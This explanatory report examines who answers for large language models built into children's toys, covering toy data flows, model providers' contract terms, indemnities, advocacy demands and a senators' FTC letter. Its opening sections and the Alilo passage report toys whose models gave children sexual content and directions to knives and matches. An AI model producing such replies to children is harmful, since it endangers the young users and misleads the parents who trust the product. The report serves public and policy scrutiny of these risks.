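# Responsibility for AI models built into children's toys and devices

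## How a general-purpose AI model ends up inside a child's toy

An AI toy is a stuffed animal, doll or robot that connects to the internet and talks with a child using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which writes a new reply to whatever a person says. The toy's maker usually rents the model from another company, which built it for general use and mainly for adults. This arrangement became the subject of a public dispute in November 2025 over Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), found that the bear would talk at length about sex and tell a user where to find knives and matches (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). FoloToy temporarily suspended sales, and, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI blocked the company's access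 to its models.

Talking toys existed before general-purpose AI models. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, sent a recording of the child's voice to a server, which picked the best match from thousands of lines that writers had composed in advance. A person had therefore written anything unsuitable the doll said, whereas a model generates Kumma's replies during the conversation. Murray and colleagues found that the toys they tested did not always give the same answer to the same question, since most models' replies are partly random.

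### One exchange, step by step

FoloToy lets technically minded owners run the toy's server themselves. According to *Using Your Own API*, which FoloToy published for these owners, the toy is only a client that sends sound out and plays back the sound it receives, while the language model runs somewhere else.

Toys differ in when they record a child's speech. PIRG tested one that records while the child holds down a button, one that wakes at a set word and keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops speaking, and one that listens the whole time. A FoloToy toy streams the sound to its server as the child talks, so whoever runs that server, normally the toy maker, has the child's voice from the start. The family can switch the toy off, and on some toys a parent can set limits in an app.

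The server sends the audio to a speech-to-text service. FoloToy's *Environment Variables* lists the default as Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition service, at OpenAI's own web address. A toy that uses this default sends OpenAI a recording of the child, not just a transcript. The toy maker can choose another service, such as Microsoft's or Alibaba's. The speech company can refuse the work, but it has no influence over what the toy answers.

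The server turns a general-purpose model into a toy by adding instructions and conversation history. FoloToy's *Role Configuration* requires a system prompt for every character the toy can play. This is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the child's words. In one sample, FoloToy has the model play "a child's companion named fofu who is kind and lively" and use language that five-year-olds understand. The sample request in the company's API guide uses only "You are a helpful assistant." as its system prompt. The software therefore requires a prompt but does not require it to mention children. Another setting determines how many earlier exchanges the server sends with the new question, for instance ten or none.

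A research system described in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), in which children design their own talking toys, handles this step more carefully. Its server places an administrative directive and a safety directive before the description of the character the child invented, although this order does not guarantee that the model will follow them. In a commercial toy, the maker writes all of this text, which most families never see, and can rewrite it in minutes. The model provider, the company that trained the model, receives the text with each request, so it could read that the user is five years old, but it cannot edit the instructions.

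The request reaches the provider's computers with a key, a code that identifies the paying account, and the model replies. The provider has already shaped the model's behavior in training, and it can run automatic checks on what passes through. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors activity for breaches of its policies. The provider can also cancel the key, which leaves the toy with no answers to play. But FoloToy built its software around OpenAI's request format, which other providers also accept, so the person running the server can move the toy to a different model by changing an address, a key and a model name.

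The model's reply may or may not pass through a filter. FoloToy's guide lists speech-to-text, a language model and text-to-speech as the server's three main components. It does not list a filter, though a company could add one to the service it runs for its own customers. Filtering is awkward because the server accepts only streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece, and the toy plays the resulting audio in sequence. A filter that waits for the complete answer makes the child wait too, while one that checks each piece may pass the opening of an answer that becomes harmful later. OpenAI offers its customers tools to detect harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers are required to use them or actually do. They did find a Google case study implying that Google's model, Gemini, helps provide guardrails for the toy maker Miko's robots, so a model provider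 may also supply part of a toy's safety system.

A text-to-speech service turns the reply into an audio file, which the toy plays, and the company that runs the service also sees the reply. Parents may find out afterwards what their child heard. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, tested three toys for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and found that the plush alien Grem and the stuffed dinosaur Bondu came with written transcripts, while the robot Miko 3 did not.

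Only the operator of the server is involved in every one of these steps. The operator is usually the toy maker, but an owner who installs FoloToy's software on a home machine takes over the prompt, the key and the choice of model. The toy maker then has no part in the conversation.

### Four ways to get a model

How much a provider can see and do depends on how the toy maker got the model in the first place.

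The closest relationship is a negotiated partnership, where the provider knows about the product before it exists. Caixin's *China's AI Toy Story* (2026) gives the example of Huawei, which worked with the startup Robopoet on a toy named Smart Hanhan. Because Huawei helped design the toy, supplies its Pangu model and sells it through its own retail network, it would struggle to shift responsibility to another company. OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel in 2025.

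A direct API account is more anonymous. The API here is the paid connection through which a product sends text or sound to a model and gets a reply. The provider receives every exchange but may not know that it comes from a toy. Futurism reports that four of the five providers PIRG tried asked for little beyond basics such as an email address and a credit card number.

Many companies rent models through an intermediary instead. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, offers models from a range of providers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock does not share conversations with the providers, and that they cannot enter the accounts in which their own models run. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules or the provider's, and that it holds the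 customer responsible for the content. Some providers require human review as a condition of access, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS carries out the review and the provider does not see the material. Providers therefore depend on AWS to notice when a toy maker breaks the rules they have written for their models.

When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its files, the provider cannot see how it is used at all. *Our Coding Adventure* (2025) studied stories to accompany Cubetto, a programming robot for preschoolers. The researchers wrote a short script that downloaded five models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and the nonprofit-built OLMo, and ran them locally. They used compressed copies repackaged by a third party, so the models' developers were not involved even in the download. A toy maker could do the same for a commercial product.

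| Route | Example | What the provider can see | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated partnership | Huawei's Pangu in Smart Hanhan | The product itself; conversations as the contract allows | Shape the product, set conditions, withdraw the model |
| Direct API account | GPT-4o in Kumma | The text of each exchange, but not necessarily that it comes from a toy | Monitor, warn, cancel the key |
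| Intermediary | A model on Amazon Bedrock | Not the conversations | Set rules for the intermediary to enforce |
| Open-weight download | Gemma or OLMo on a local machine | Nothing | Attach a license, and go to court if it learns of a breach |

One toy can draw on several of these routes. FoloToy's *Getting Started* lists 19 language model services that its server supports. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Bedrock as intermediaries, and Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. The model can also vary by country. BubblePal, a talking pendant that clips onto a child's existing toys, uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Doubao in China and can work with ChatGPT overseas, according to Newsgd's *Shenzhen's toy industry gets an AI makeover*. Two children with the same pendant may therefore be talking to models from different companies under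 different laws.

### From provider to family

The full chain runs from the model provider, sometimes through an intermediary, to the toy maker, then to a shop or online marketplace, and finally to the parent who buys the toy and the child who talks to it. Regulators are outside this chain but can act on several of the parties in it.

Parents can see very little of how a model gets into a toy. Curio, which makes a talking rocket as well as Grem, names OpenAI and the AI company Perplexity only in the fine print, in a list of "operators" that may receive a child's information. Murray and colleagues could not tell from that list which models the rocket used. Neither the packaging nor the product page for Miko 3 named a model.

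Many companies work in the middle of the chain. Over 1,500 AI toy companies were operating in China by October 2025. A later count from the business registry Qichacha, reported by Newsgd, found 2,450 by the end of that year, but it covers all companies related to smart toys, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth. China's industry ministry valued the country's AI toy market at about 24.6 billion yuan in 2024 and projected around 29 billion (roughly $4 billion) for 2025. Investors told Caixin that the technical barriers to entry are low, and Zhang (2025) reports in *China’s Booming AI Toy Industry Faces Shakeout Soon, Experts Predict* that, according to industry insiders, most of the toys share the same basic hardware. In the United States, campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's site in November 2026, priced from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's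 *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,004 American parents of children aged eight and under in early December 2025. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that 15% had already bought an AI toy, another 10% definitely planned to, and 49% had either bought one or were considering it. Among parents whose children used such toys, Common Sense Media found that 4% reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% were unsure. If the users are roughly the same people as the buyers, those two percentages are based on only about 150 families. Still, it is unsurprising that a third of parents were unsure when the conversation happens in a bedroom and any transcript is in an app.

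### What it means to answer for a toy

People who argue over who should "answer for" a toy's words often mean different things. They may mean preventing harm, which depends on who can rewrite the prompt, add a filter, retrain the model or cancel the key. They may mean owing a duty under a contract. OpenAI's usage policies require companies that deploy its models to "keep minors safe," and a toy maker that fails to do so has broken a promise made to OpenAI, not to the child. They may mean paying damages, which a court decides after someone has been harmed, and which are worth little if the company has no money or is out of reach. Or they may mean explaining oneself in public. When Common Sense Media published its findings, Curio gave Klein a statement about parental control and heightened responsibility, while the makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not reply.

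A company can issue a statement about a problem with its toy without fixing it. Alilo, which sells a talking plastic bunny for children as young as three, told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG's tests. PIRG retested the bunny in 2026, and it again gave sexually explicit answers.

Four positions dominate the dispute over AI toys, and each leans on a different mix of these meanings.

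1. The toy maker answers, because it chose to sell to children, wrote the instructions and accepted the provider's terms.
2. The model provider answers, because it profits from a model that it considers unsuitable for children and, as PIRG's R.J. Cross told Daily Voice, leaves it "up to unvetted third parties to make it safe."
3. The law should divide responsibility along the supply chain, giving each company the duties that match what it can see and change.
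4. Nobody should be selling these toys yet: more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay in November 2026 to suspend sales until independent tests show the toys to be safe, and by December 3, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), consumer advocates were urging American states to ban them.

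## The case that the toy maker answers, and the contracts that say so

Most model providers hold that the toy maker is responsible for what its toy tells a child, and they say so in the standard terms a toy maker accepts when it opens an account.

Those who hold the toy maker responsible argue that it chose to put the model in front of young children. Instructions for lighting a match are useful to an adult on a camping trip and dangerous to a four-year-old, and a general-purpose model has to serve the adult too. The toy maker also writes the system prompt, picks the model, decides whether to add a filter, and can hold as many test conversations as it likes before shipping the toy. Money from sales could pay for that testing. Because the toy maker deals with parents through the box and the app, it can ask for their consent, while the model provider usually has no contact with the family.

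Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes this argument most directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that "you control your product's design, user base, and content flows," and concludes that they are best placed to deal with their product's risks.

The case for holding the toy maker responsible is stronger because switching models is easy. A provider that refuses to supply a toy may only send its maker to a competitor, while a maker that decides not to sell to three-year-olds stops the product altogether.

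Still, the toy maker may be the only one who knows the user is a child on the day the account opens, but the provider may soon learn this from the toy's system prompt. The argument is also limited, because Anthropic claims only that developers are best placed to handle risks specific to their product. A toy maker can write a better prompt but cannot retrain Claude. Anthropic itself trains its models to refuse requests that sexualize or endanger minors, and it monitors its services for such material.

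OpenAI has taken a similar position in public since the Kumma affair. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (Veltman, 2025) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila on the suspension of FoloToy. Raila said that OpenAI prohibits any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualize anyone under 18, that these rules "apply to every developer using our API," and that the company monitors and enforces them. OpenAI later told PIRG that it also runs classifiers, programs that automatically label text passing through a service, to help prevent harm to minors. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (Landymore) reports that OpenAI still supplies several makers of children's toys and has described keeping minors safe as their responsibility rather than its own.

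### OpenAI: toys allowed if they keep to the rules

OpenAI does not forbid the use of its models in toys. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, apply to everyone who uses its services. Customers may not expose minors to age-inappropriate content, such as graphic sexual or violent material. They also may not promote dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods to minors, or use the service for underage sexual or violent roleplay. These rules appear under a heading about teenagers, and none is specific to children as young as three.

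Kumma's sexual conversations would clearly break the rule on age-inappropriate content if a child heard them. Its directions for finding knives and matches are harder to classify, since they are not violent content in any ordinary sense. For those, OpenAI would have to rely on its broader rule that nobody may use its tools to endanger anyone under 18.

The customer is in breach even though OpenAI's own model writes such replies. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its commercial contract, likewise makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs." The customer owns the outputs and must evaluate whether they are appropriate for its purpose. No employee can check a toy's answer before the child hears it, so the toy maker can only do this by testing beforehand and filtering automatically.

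The same agreement bars customers from letting minors use the service without the consent of a parent or guardian. An earlier contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, had that rule and also prohibited customers from sending OpenAI any personal information of children under 13. A toy that streams a child's voice or passes on a child's name would have struggled to comply. The matching list of restrictions in the May 2025 agreement omits this prohibition. That removed what looks like the biggest contractual obstacle for makers of toys for young children, though they still have to obey privacy law.

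OpenAI used to look more closely at what its customers were building. Until November 2022, developers had to register their applications; the company then switched to automated and manual monitoring for breaches. Companies now need OpenAI's advance approval to give third parties direct access to its models, or to use the models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. A product that merely runs on the models, such as a talking bear, needs no such approval.

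OpenAI does publish advice, but *Build with child safety in mind* concentrates on sexual abuse material and on users who try to create or share it, and it makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. With a toy, the user is a child who has done nothing wrong, and the danger is the model's reply. The guide does point developers to a separate moderation tool that can flag sexual content involving minors in text, which a toy maker could use as one part of a filter.

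If a customer breaks the rules, OpenAI may suspend its access, normally after trying to give notice. OpenAI agrees to help restore access promptly once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem.

### Anthropic: toys allowed, with a list of safeguards

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires products serving minors to comply with a separate set of guidelines. The guidelines list age verification, content filtering, monitoring and reporting, and educational material for the young users. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which organizations should use alongside their other measures because such prompts "are not infallible." Organizations must also comply with privacy laws such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the American law on collecting personal information online from children under 13.

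Developers must comply with the guidelines, but most are worded as things organizations "should" do, and Anthropic says safeguards "may include" the listed measures. Anthropic commits to auditing organizations periodically. If it finds a high rate of violations at an organization that lacks the recommended safeguards, it may ask the organization to add them, and it may suspend the account if the organization refuses or the violations continue. A toy maker that launches with no filter could therefore argue that it has not yet broken a firm rule. If the toy then produces sexually explicit content, however, the maker is in breach regardless of its safeguards, because Anthropic bans such content for all users.

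Anthropic requires a toy maker that uses Claude to disclose that users are talking to an AI system. This will mean little to a three-year-old, though it may help a parent. The product does not have to name Claude or Anthropic, so a toy maker can comply and still leave parents unable to find out whose model the toy uses.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic can therefore ask a customer whether it makes toys. Customers must also judge whether the model's output suits their purpose, with human review where appropriate.

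### Google forbids toys, and SpaceXSI sets no age

By contrast, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective since March 23, prohibit customers from using the API in any service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. Because of the "likely to be accessed" wording, a company cannot avoid the ban by printing "for all ages" on the box of a plush dinosaur if children are likely to use it.

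A ban is much easier to apply than a set of conditions. Google can establish a breach from an advertisement for a children's robot that runs on the Gemini API, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would have to find out how the robot behaves. The disadvantage is that Google's ban also shuts out careful toy makers.

Google's ban covers the Gemini API but not Google Cloud, whose customers work under separate terms. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News report, describes five toys as apparent violations, based on claims that they use Google's systems. They may be, if the claims are true and the makers use the Gemini API. A toy maker that gets Gemini through Google Cloud is not covered by this particular ban, which could also explain Google's case study about Miko.

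The Gemini terms build on Google's older general API terms (Google, 2021), which allow Google to monitor a customer's use of the APIs and try out the customer's product. Google may also suspend access without notice if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the terms.

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, has a different kind of contract. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) named X.AI LLC as the contracting company in May, and by October the company's name was SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The current version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), covers business users who are at least 18 but sets no minimum age for the people who use a customer's product. As NBC News Clone points out, xAI's consumer terms do exclude children under 13. SpaceXSI warns business customers that output may be "objectionable, inappropriate, offensive" and leaves it to them to judge whether it is suitable.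 They must also follow SpaceXSI (2026)'s acceptable use policy, and breaking it can cost them the account.

SpaceXSI requires customers to send personal data only through a version of its API that deletes content within an hour and keeps no logs, even for safety purposes. A child's name is personal data, so a toy maker that follows the rule protects the child's privacy but leaves SpaceXSI with no record to examine after a bad conversation.

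SpaceXSI can block particular replies without warning. Before suspending a customer for a breach, it normally allows at least two business days to fix the problem. It can skip the wait in several cases, including illegal activity, repeated serious violations, and imminent harm to its own systems or to other customers. These exceptions don't include imminent harm to a child using the customer's product, although SpaceXSI also reserves the right to take any other remedial action it thinks appropriate.

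Most of these controls do not apply to open-weight models. Meta bars children under 13 from its own chatbot, as Landymore notes, but the company cannot monitor or suspend a toy that runs on a downloaded copy of Llama.

### The terms side by side

The minimum ages in the table come from the providers or from published reviews. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, or higher where a country requires it, and Common Sense Media's *Grok by xAI* reports the same minimum for Grok.

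| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for its own chatbot | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | 18 | 13, according to NBC News Clone | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 |
| Is a children's toy allowed? | Yes, on conditions | Yes, on conditions | No | The agreement sets no age for end users |
| Safeguards | Keep inappropriate content from minors, by whatever means | Filtering, monitoring and age checks recommended; AI disclosure compulsory | None that would make a toy acceptable | Judge whether output is suitable |
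| Children's data | Consent of a parent or guardian | Compliance with privacy law, such as COPPA | No permitted use in a toy | Personal data only through the no-retention API |
| Inspection | Monitors use of the API | Periodic audits; can ask customers to verify identity and use | Monitors use; may try the customer's product | Monitors use; can request records after a suspected breach |
| Suspension | For a breach, usually with notice | On reasonable belief in a breach | On reasonable belief in a breach, without notice | Usually after two business days to fix the problem |
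| Claims the toy maker must cover | Any related to its product | Those related to inputs or to breaking the rules | Those arising from misuse, a breach, or content sent through the API | Any related to its product |
| Most the provider owes the toy maker | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

The last two rows have exceptions, for instance for gross negligence in OpenAI's agreement.

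Providers drafted all of these terms, and a toy maker that pays by credit card accepts them without negotiating. The terms are good evidence of what providers want but weak evidence that the arrangement is fair. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that only the toy maker can do anything about a toy, because they let providers monitor conversations, demand information and cut off access. Almost all of these powers are optional. The exception is Anthropic's commitment to carry out audits, which a family could not easily enforce. Google and SpaceXSI both state that their agreements give no rights to outsiders.

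### An indemnity and a cap at work

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses. A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. An invented case under OpenAI's May 2025 terms shows how the two interact.

A small toy maker has paid OpenAI $60,000 in fees over the past year. Its bear tells a six-year-old how to strike a match, and the child is badly burned. The family sues both companies. Suppose the court orders the toy maker to pay $1 million and OpenAI to pay $800,000, with each company liable only for its own share. OpenAI has also spent $200,000 on lawyers. (A real court might decide that OpenAI owes nothing.)

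OpenAI's customers promise to cover third-party claims related to their own applications, including reasonable legal fees. The bear is such an application, so the toy maker owes OpenAI $1 million on top of the $1 million it owes the family.

The agreement exempts indemnities from the cap, so the cap does not help the toy maker here. It does protect OpenAI if the toy maker complains that the model was faulty. The toy maker can recover at most $60,000 (its fees for the previous 12 months), and it cannot claim lost profits unless there was gross negligence or willful misconduct. It must also bring that complaint to arbitration instead of a court.

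The agreement does not change the family's claims, because the family never signed it. The cap does not limit what a court can award the family, and the indemnity does not require the family to collect OpenAI's share from the toy maker. OpenAI owes the family $800,000 even if the toy maker never reimburses OpenAI.

But the indemnity can still cost the family money, because it lets the provider compete with them for whatever the toy maker has left. Suppose that is only $300,000. Without an indemnity, the family could collect all of it and end up with $1.1 million. With one, the toy maker owes OpenAI as much as it owes the family. If they split the money equally, each gets $150,000. The family ends up with $950,000 in total, and OpenAI still loses $850,000, so an indemnity from a company that cannot pay is worth little to the provider.

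Other contracts could produce a different result. Anthropic's customers agree to cover claims related to a breach of its usage rules or to their "Inputs," which include whatever a user submits. If the toy maker had installed every recommended safeguard and the model explained the match anyway, the toy maker would argue that it broke no rule, and Anthropic could reply that the child's question was itself an input. Customers don't have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. The Gemini API terms leave less to argue about because Google forbids children's toys. A business that builds one with the API has already broken the terms and must cover claims arising from that breach. The ban therefore protects Google financially even if Google never notices the toy.

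SpaceXSI's agreement comes closest to covering the family, because it requires customers to maintain legally enforceable terms with their end users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as the agreement itself does. A five-year-old cannot make an enforceable contract, so a parent would have to accept the terms, probably in an app. A court would have to decide whether the parent's acceptance can limit an injured child's claim.

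### Closed to children, sold on for children

R.J. Cross of PIRG objects that providers contradict themselves when they let almost anyone with a credit card use their technology to make products for young children, but have not released a version of their own chatbots that is safe for those children. Anthropic lets customers put Claude in toys for four-year-olds, though it bars 17-year-olds from its own consumer chatbot. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told NBC News that AI companies and toy makers were having a "who's on first?" debate, and that both have a long history of avoiding accountability.

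OpenAI replied to PIRG that every developer must follow its rules and that it acts against those who break them. Anthropic's spokesperson told NBC News that its users must be adults because young people are at higher risk of bad outcomes from talking with chatbots. The spokesperson also said developers must add age-appropriate guardrails and disclose the use of AI. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC's requests for comment.

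The argument behind these replies is reasonable. A minimum age for ChatGPT or Claude applies to an open-ended product that will discuss almost anything, and a toy can be much narrower. A bear that only tells stories about a fixed cast of animals, with a filter on every reply, might suit a child who should not be using ChatGPT. If so, it is consistent to bar children from the chatbot and allow them the bear.

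That defense depends on the toy maker building the narrower product, and PIRG found that most providers asked nothing about this at sign-up. It also works better for some harms than for others. Guardrails can stop a toy from talking about sex or matches, but Anthropic's explanation of its age limit seems to imply that part of the danger to young people comes from conversing with a chatbot at all. If so, a toy with effective guardrails still exposes a child to that danger, perhaps more so when its maker sells it as a best friend.

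OpenAI's partnership with Mattel suggests that at least one large toy company is not rushing to sell AI products to young children. Veltman reported in November 2025 that the initial products are for families and older customers, not children under 13. OpenAI's standard terms do not impose that age limit on the smaller toy makers that pay to use its models.

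## The case that the model provider answers

PIRG does not accept that a model provider can hand over responsibility for children's safety by contract. Its president, Faye Park, explained why in a May 2026 email to supporters, which Giese reposted in *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* Like Cross, she points out the contradiction that companies say their chatbots are not for children but rent the same models to toy makers. The companies check almost nothing about these customers, who often don't even have to disclose that a product is for children, and some of the toys fail basic safety tests. Park concludes that AI companies should not be able to "outsource something as important as child safety" to companies the public knows nothing about.

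Cross told Landymore that the companies are "walking away" from child safety. On this view, the provider is at fault for selling access without checking the buyer, even if the toy turns out to be harmless.

Park overstates her case when she writes that the companies themselves have said their products are not safe for children under 13. OpenAI's public guidance, as two senators paraphrase it in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), is that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 and could produce inappropriate output. COPPA stops applying at 13, so a company might choose that minimum age for legal reasons alone, without admitting any danger. But the warning about inappropriate output supports PIRG's argument, since a toy maker pays to use the same kind of model.

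### Five facts and a moral claim

Inconsistency alone would not make a provider responsible for what a toy tells a child. A fuller version of the argument has six premises:

1. The provider made the capability that does the harm.
2. It knows the model's failures better than anyone else does.
3. It earns money from each exchange between a child and a toy.
4. It can act on every toy that uses its model at once.
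5. Courts and regulators can reach it more easily than they can reach a small foreign seller.
6. A company in this position has a duty to make its model safe for the children who will use it, or to keep it away from them.

The first five claims are factual, so evidence can support or undermine them. The sixth is a moral claim, and someone could accept the other five and still reject it.

It is easy to show that the capability came from the provider. Nobody at FoloToy wrote Kumma's directions for finding knives. A toy maker's prompt can make such a reply more or less likely, but the model could already produce it.

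The claim about knowledge is only partly true. A provider can see how its model fails across many products. Fairplay (2026) warned in a joint letter with PIRG that a toy's guardrails can break down over longer conversations, and a provider might notice that weakness in a homework app before any toy maker does. But a provider may know little about how four-year-olds talk to a toy bear. PIRG also did not need inside knowledge to find the failures. In Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026), Cross said that toy companies could have "easily spotted" many of them by looking more diligently.

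Providers generally charge for API use by volume, so they earn more the longer a child talks. Some toy makers also have continuing income. Alilo, for example, charges $4.99 a month for its bunny's chatbot, according to Daily Voice. But speech services and cloud hosts charge for use too, so the model provider is not the only company that earns from each exchange. The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from a toy.

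Fairplay's *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (2026) warns that companies can change the AI inside a toy remotely at any time. The same ability lets a model provider fix thousands of toys in people's homes without a recall, but only if the toys use its own service. If the provider stops the model from explaining to anyone how to use matches, the model will also refuse an adult on a camping trip. To restrict only toys, the provider has to know which accounts belong to them.

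Whether a model provider is easier to sue than a toy company depends on the companies. According to Fairplay, little-known third-party vendors sold most of the AI toys that campaigners found on Amazon. An American family would probably find it easier to sue OpenAI than one of these vendors, but easier to sue Mattel than DeepSeek. Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, points out that a toy is "a specific item with an identifiable manufacturer," so someone can be held accountable when it fails. Hinduja makes this point to oppose a sales ban, not to defend providers, but it applies here too. Identifying the manufacturer is of limited use, though, if it is abroad and has no money. How easily a company can be sued also has no bearing on whether it is at fault, so OpenAI's wealth is a reason to sue it but not evidence that it did anything wrong.

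That leaves the moral claim, which I think is where the two sides really disagree.

Providers hold that a customer's promise to protect children is enough, at least until they detect a breach. PIRG holds that a company that considers its product unsuitable for children should find out which customers plan to give it to children. A promise is less reliable when nobody has checked the customer making it. Providers can also less easily claim to be surprised since November 2025, when the Kumma findings showed everyone in the industry what could happen.

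### What the critics want from providers

The most modest demand is that providers keep a register of developers who plan to make children's products. Cross told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for kids. A provider would need to add one question to its sign-up form, ask existing customers the same question, and keep the answers up to date. Dishonest developers could lie, but a false answer would give the provider a clear reason to close the account. The provider could also apply stricter filters to the accounts on the list. Each company would keep its own list under Cross's proposal, and opening a register to regulators would probably require a law.

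Reviewing toys before granting access to the model would cost the provider more, because it would need a standard for children's products, staff to apply it, and a rule for when a toy must be reviewed again, since a toy maker can rewrite its prompt the day after approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI already requires approval for services that pass on direct access to its models. OpenAI could extend that requirement to children's products.

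Amazon has introduced something similar for sellers. Brands must get approval before selling AI toys there and meet additional safety and privacy requirements, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that a few toys had still slipped through and that it was unclear how Amazon would decide on approvals. A provider's review could have the same problems.

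Franz seems to want more than review. She told NBC News that AI companies must ensure that their models "are not used in children's products," which, taken literally, would rule out even a toy that passed every check.

Cross's complaint that no company has released a child-safe chatbot implies another remedy, a model trained for children. The provider would have to decide what suits a four-year-old and what suits a ten-year-old, train the model accordingly, and test it in long conversations. It would also need the register to stop toy makers from choosing the adult model instead. OpenAI has built a version of ChatGPT for people under 18 that treats sensitive topics differently, but a version suitable for a teenager may not suit a preschooler. A children's model could refuse to answer questions about matches without inconveniencing adults. It would not satisfy critics who object to children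 forming attachments to any chatbot.

Campaigners have demanded disclosure mainly from toy makers. In January 2026, 67 organizations and 42 individuals signed the joint letter from PIRG and Fairplay to Mattel, Miko, Curio, FoloToy, Little Learners Toys and Keyi Robot. They complained that companies reveal too little about which models they use, how they test their toys, what guardrails they have and what happens to children's data. They also asked the six companies to publish their answers to an inquiry by Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. Those answers might not identify the models, because the senators, whose eight questions Fairplay reprinted, did not ask which model a toy uses. Their closest question was whether toys share data with third parties such as AI model providers.

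Disclosure would require a toy maker to name the model on the box or product page and update the information whenever it switched models. Providers might have to confirm the information, since only they can check it against their customer records. PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's systems, but NBC News Clone notes that some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both OpenAI and Google.

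Finally, critics want providers to be accountable, which could include legal liability. Park's email calls for accountability but does not specify how to achieve it. For a provider to owe damages, a court or legislature would have to decide when a model's reply makes its developer responsible, and a family would need a record of the conversation to show what the toy told their child. Even then, the indemnities in providers' contracts could require the toy maker to cover the damages, if it can afford to. To make providers bear the cost themselves, a legislature would also have to restrict those indemnities.

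### The senators' letter to the Federal Trade Commission

Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), on March 12, 2026. The FTC enforces American consumer protection law and COPPA. It was already studying AI companions under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it order companies to supply information without first accusing them of anything. The senators supported that study and also asked the FTC to act against "any company" whose use or promotion of AI in toys is unfair or deceptive, to seek a court order halting such marketing, and to investigate and punish violations of COPPA.

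The senators name OpenAI several times. They write that its GPT models "were never designed for children," and they raise "troubling questions" about why the company would agree to work with Mattel. But they close by asking for an investigation of "AI-enabled toy companies." They do not ask the FTC to make providers vet customers, keep a register or train a model for children.

The announcement, Office of Senator Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), focuses even more on toy makers. It describes the targets as "Mattel and other toy companies" and calls for action against companies that "dismiss OpenAI's warning" about children under 13. The senators use the warning mainly against the toy makers who ignored it, whereas PIRG cites it as evidence against OpenAI, because OpenAI kept supplying toy makers after giving it.

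The FTC's powers may partly explain the difference. Toy makers advertise "a safe, gentle friend," so they are the obvious targets for a charge of deception. A provider that has told parents nothing about a toy has not deceived them. The FTC could instead allege an unfair practice, one that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Parents can hardly avoid a model that the box does not name. The phrase "any company" leaves room for such a case against a provider, although the senators do not make it.

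### Could providers do what the critics ask?

Providers cannot test every product built on their models, but PIRG's argument only requires them to examine products for children. If a provider has 500 toy makers as customers and spends 20 hours reviewing each, the reviews take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six full-time employees. If every toy maker changes its prompt once a month and each change needs a new review, the provider needs about 70 employees. Automated tests could handle many of the repeat reviews, but no review could guarantee that a toy is safe, because a model may answer the same question differently on different days.

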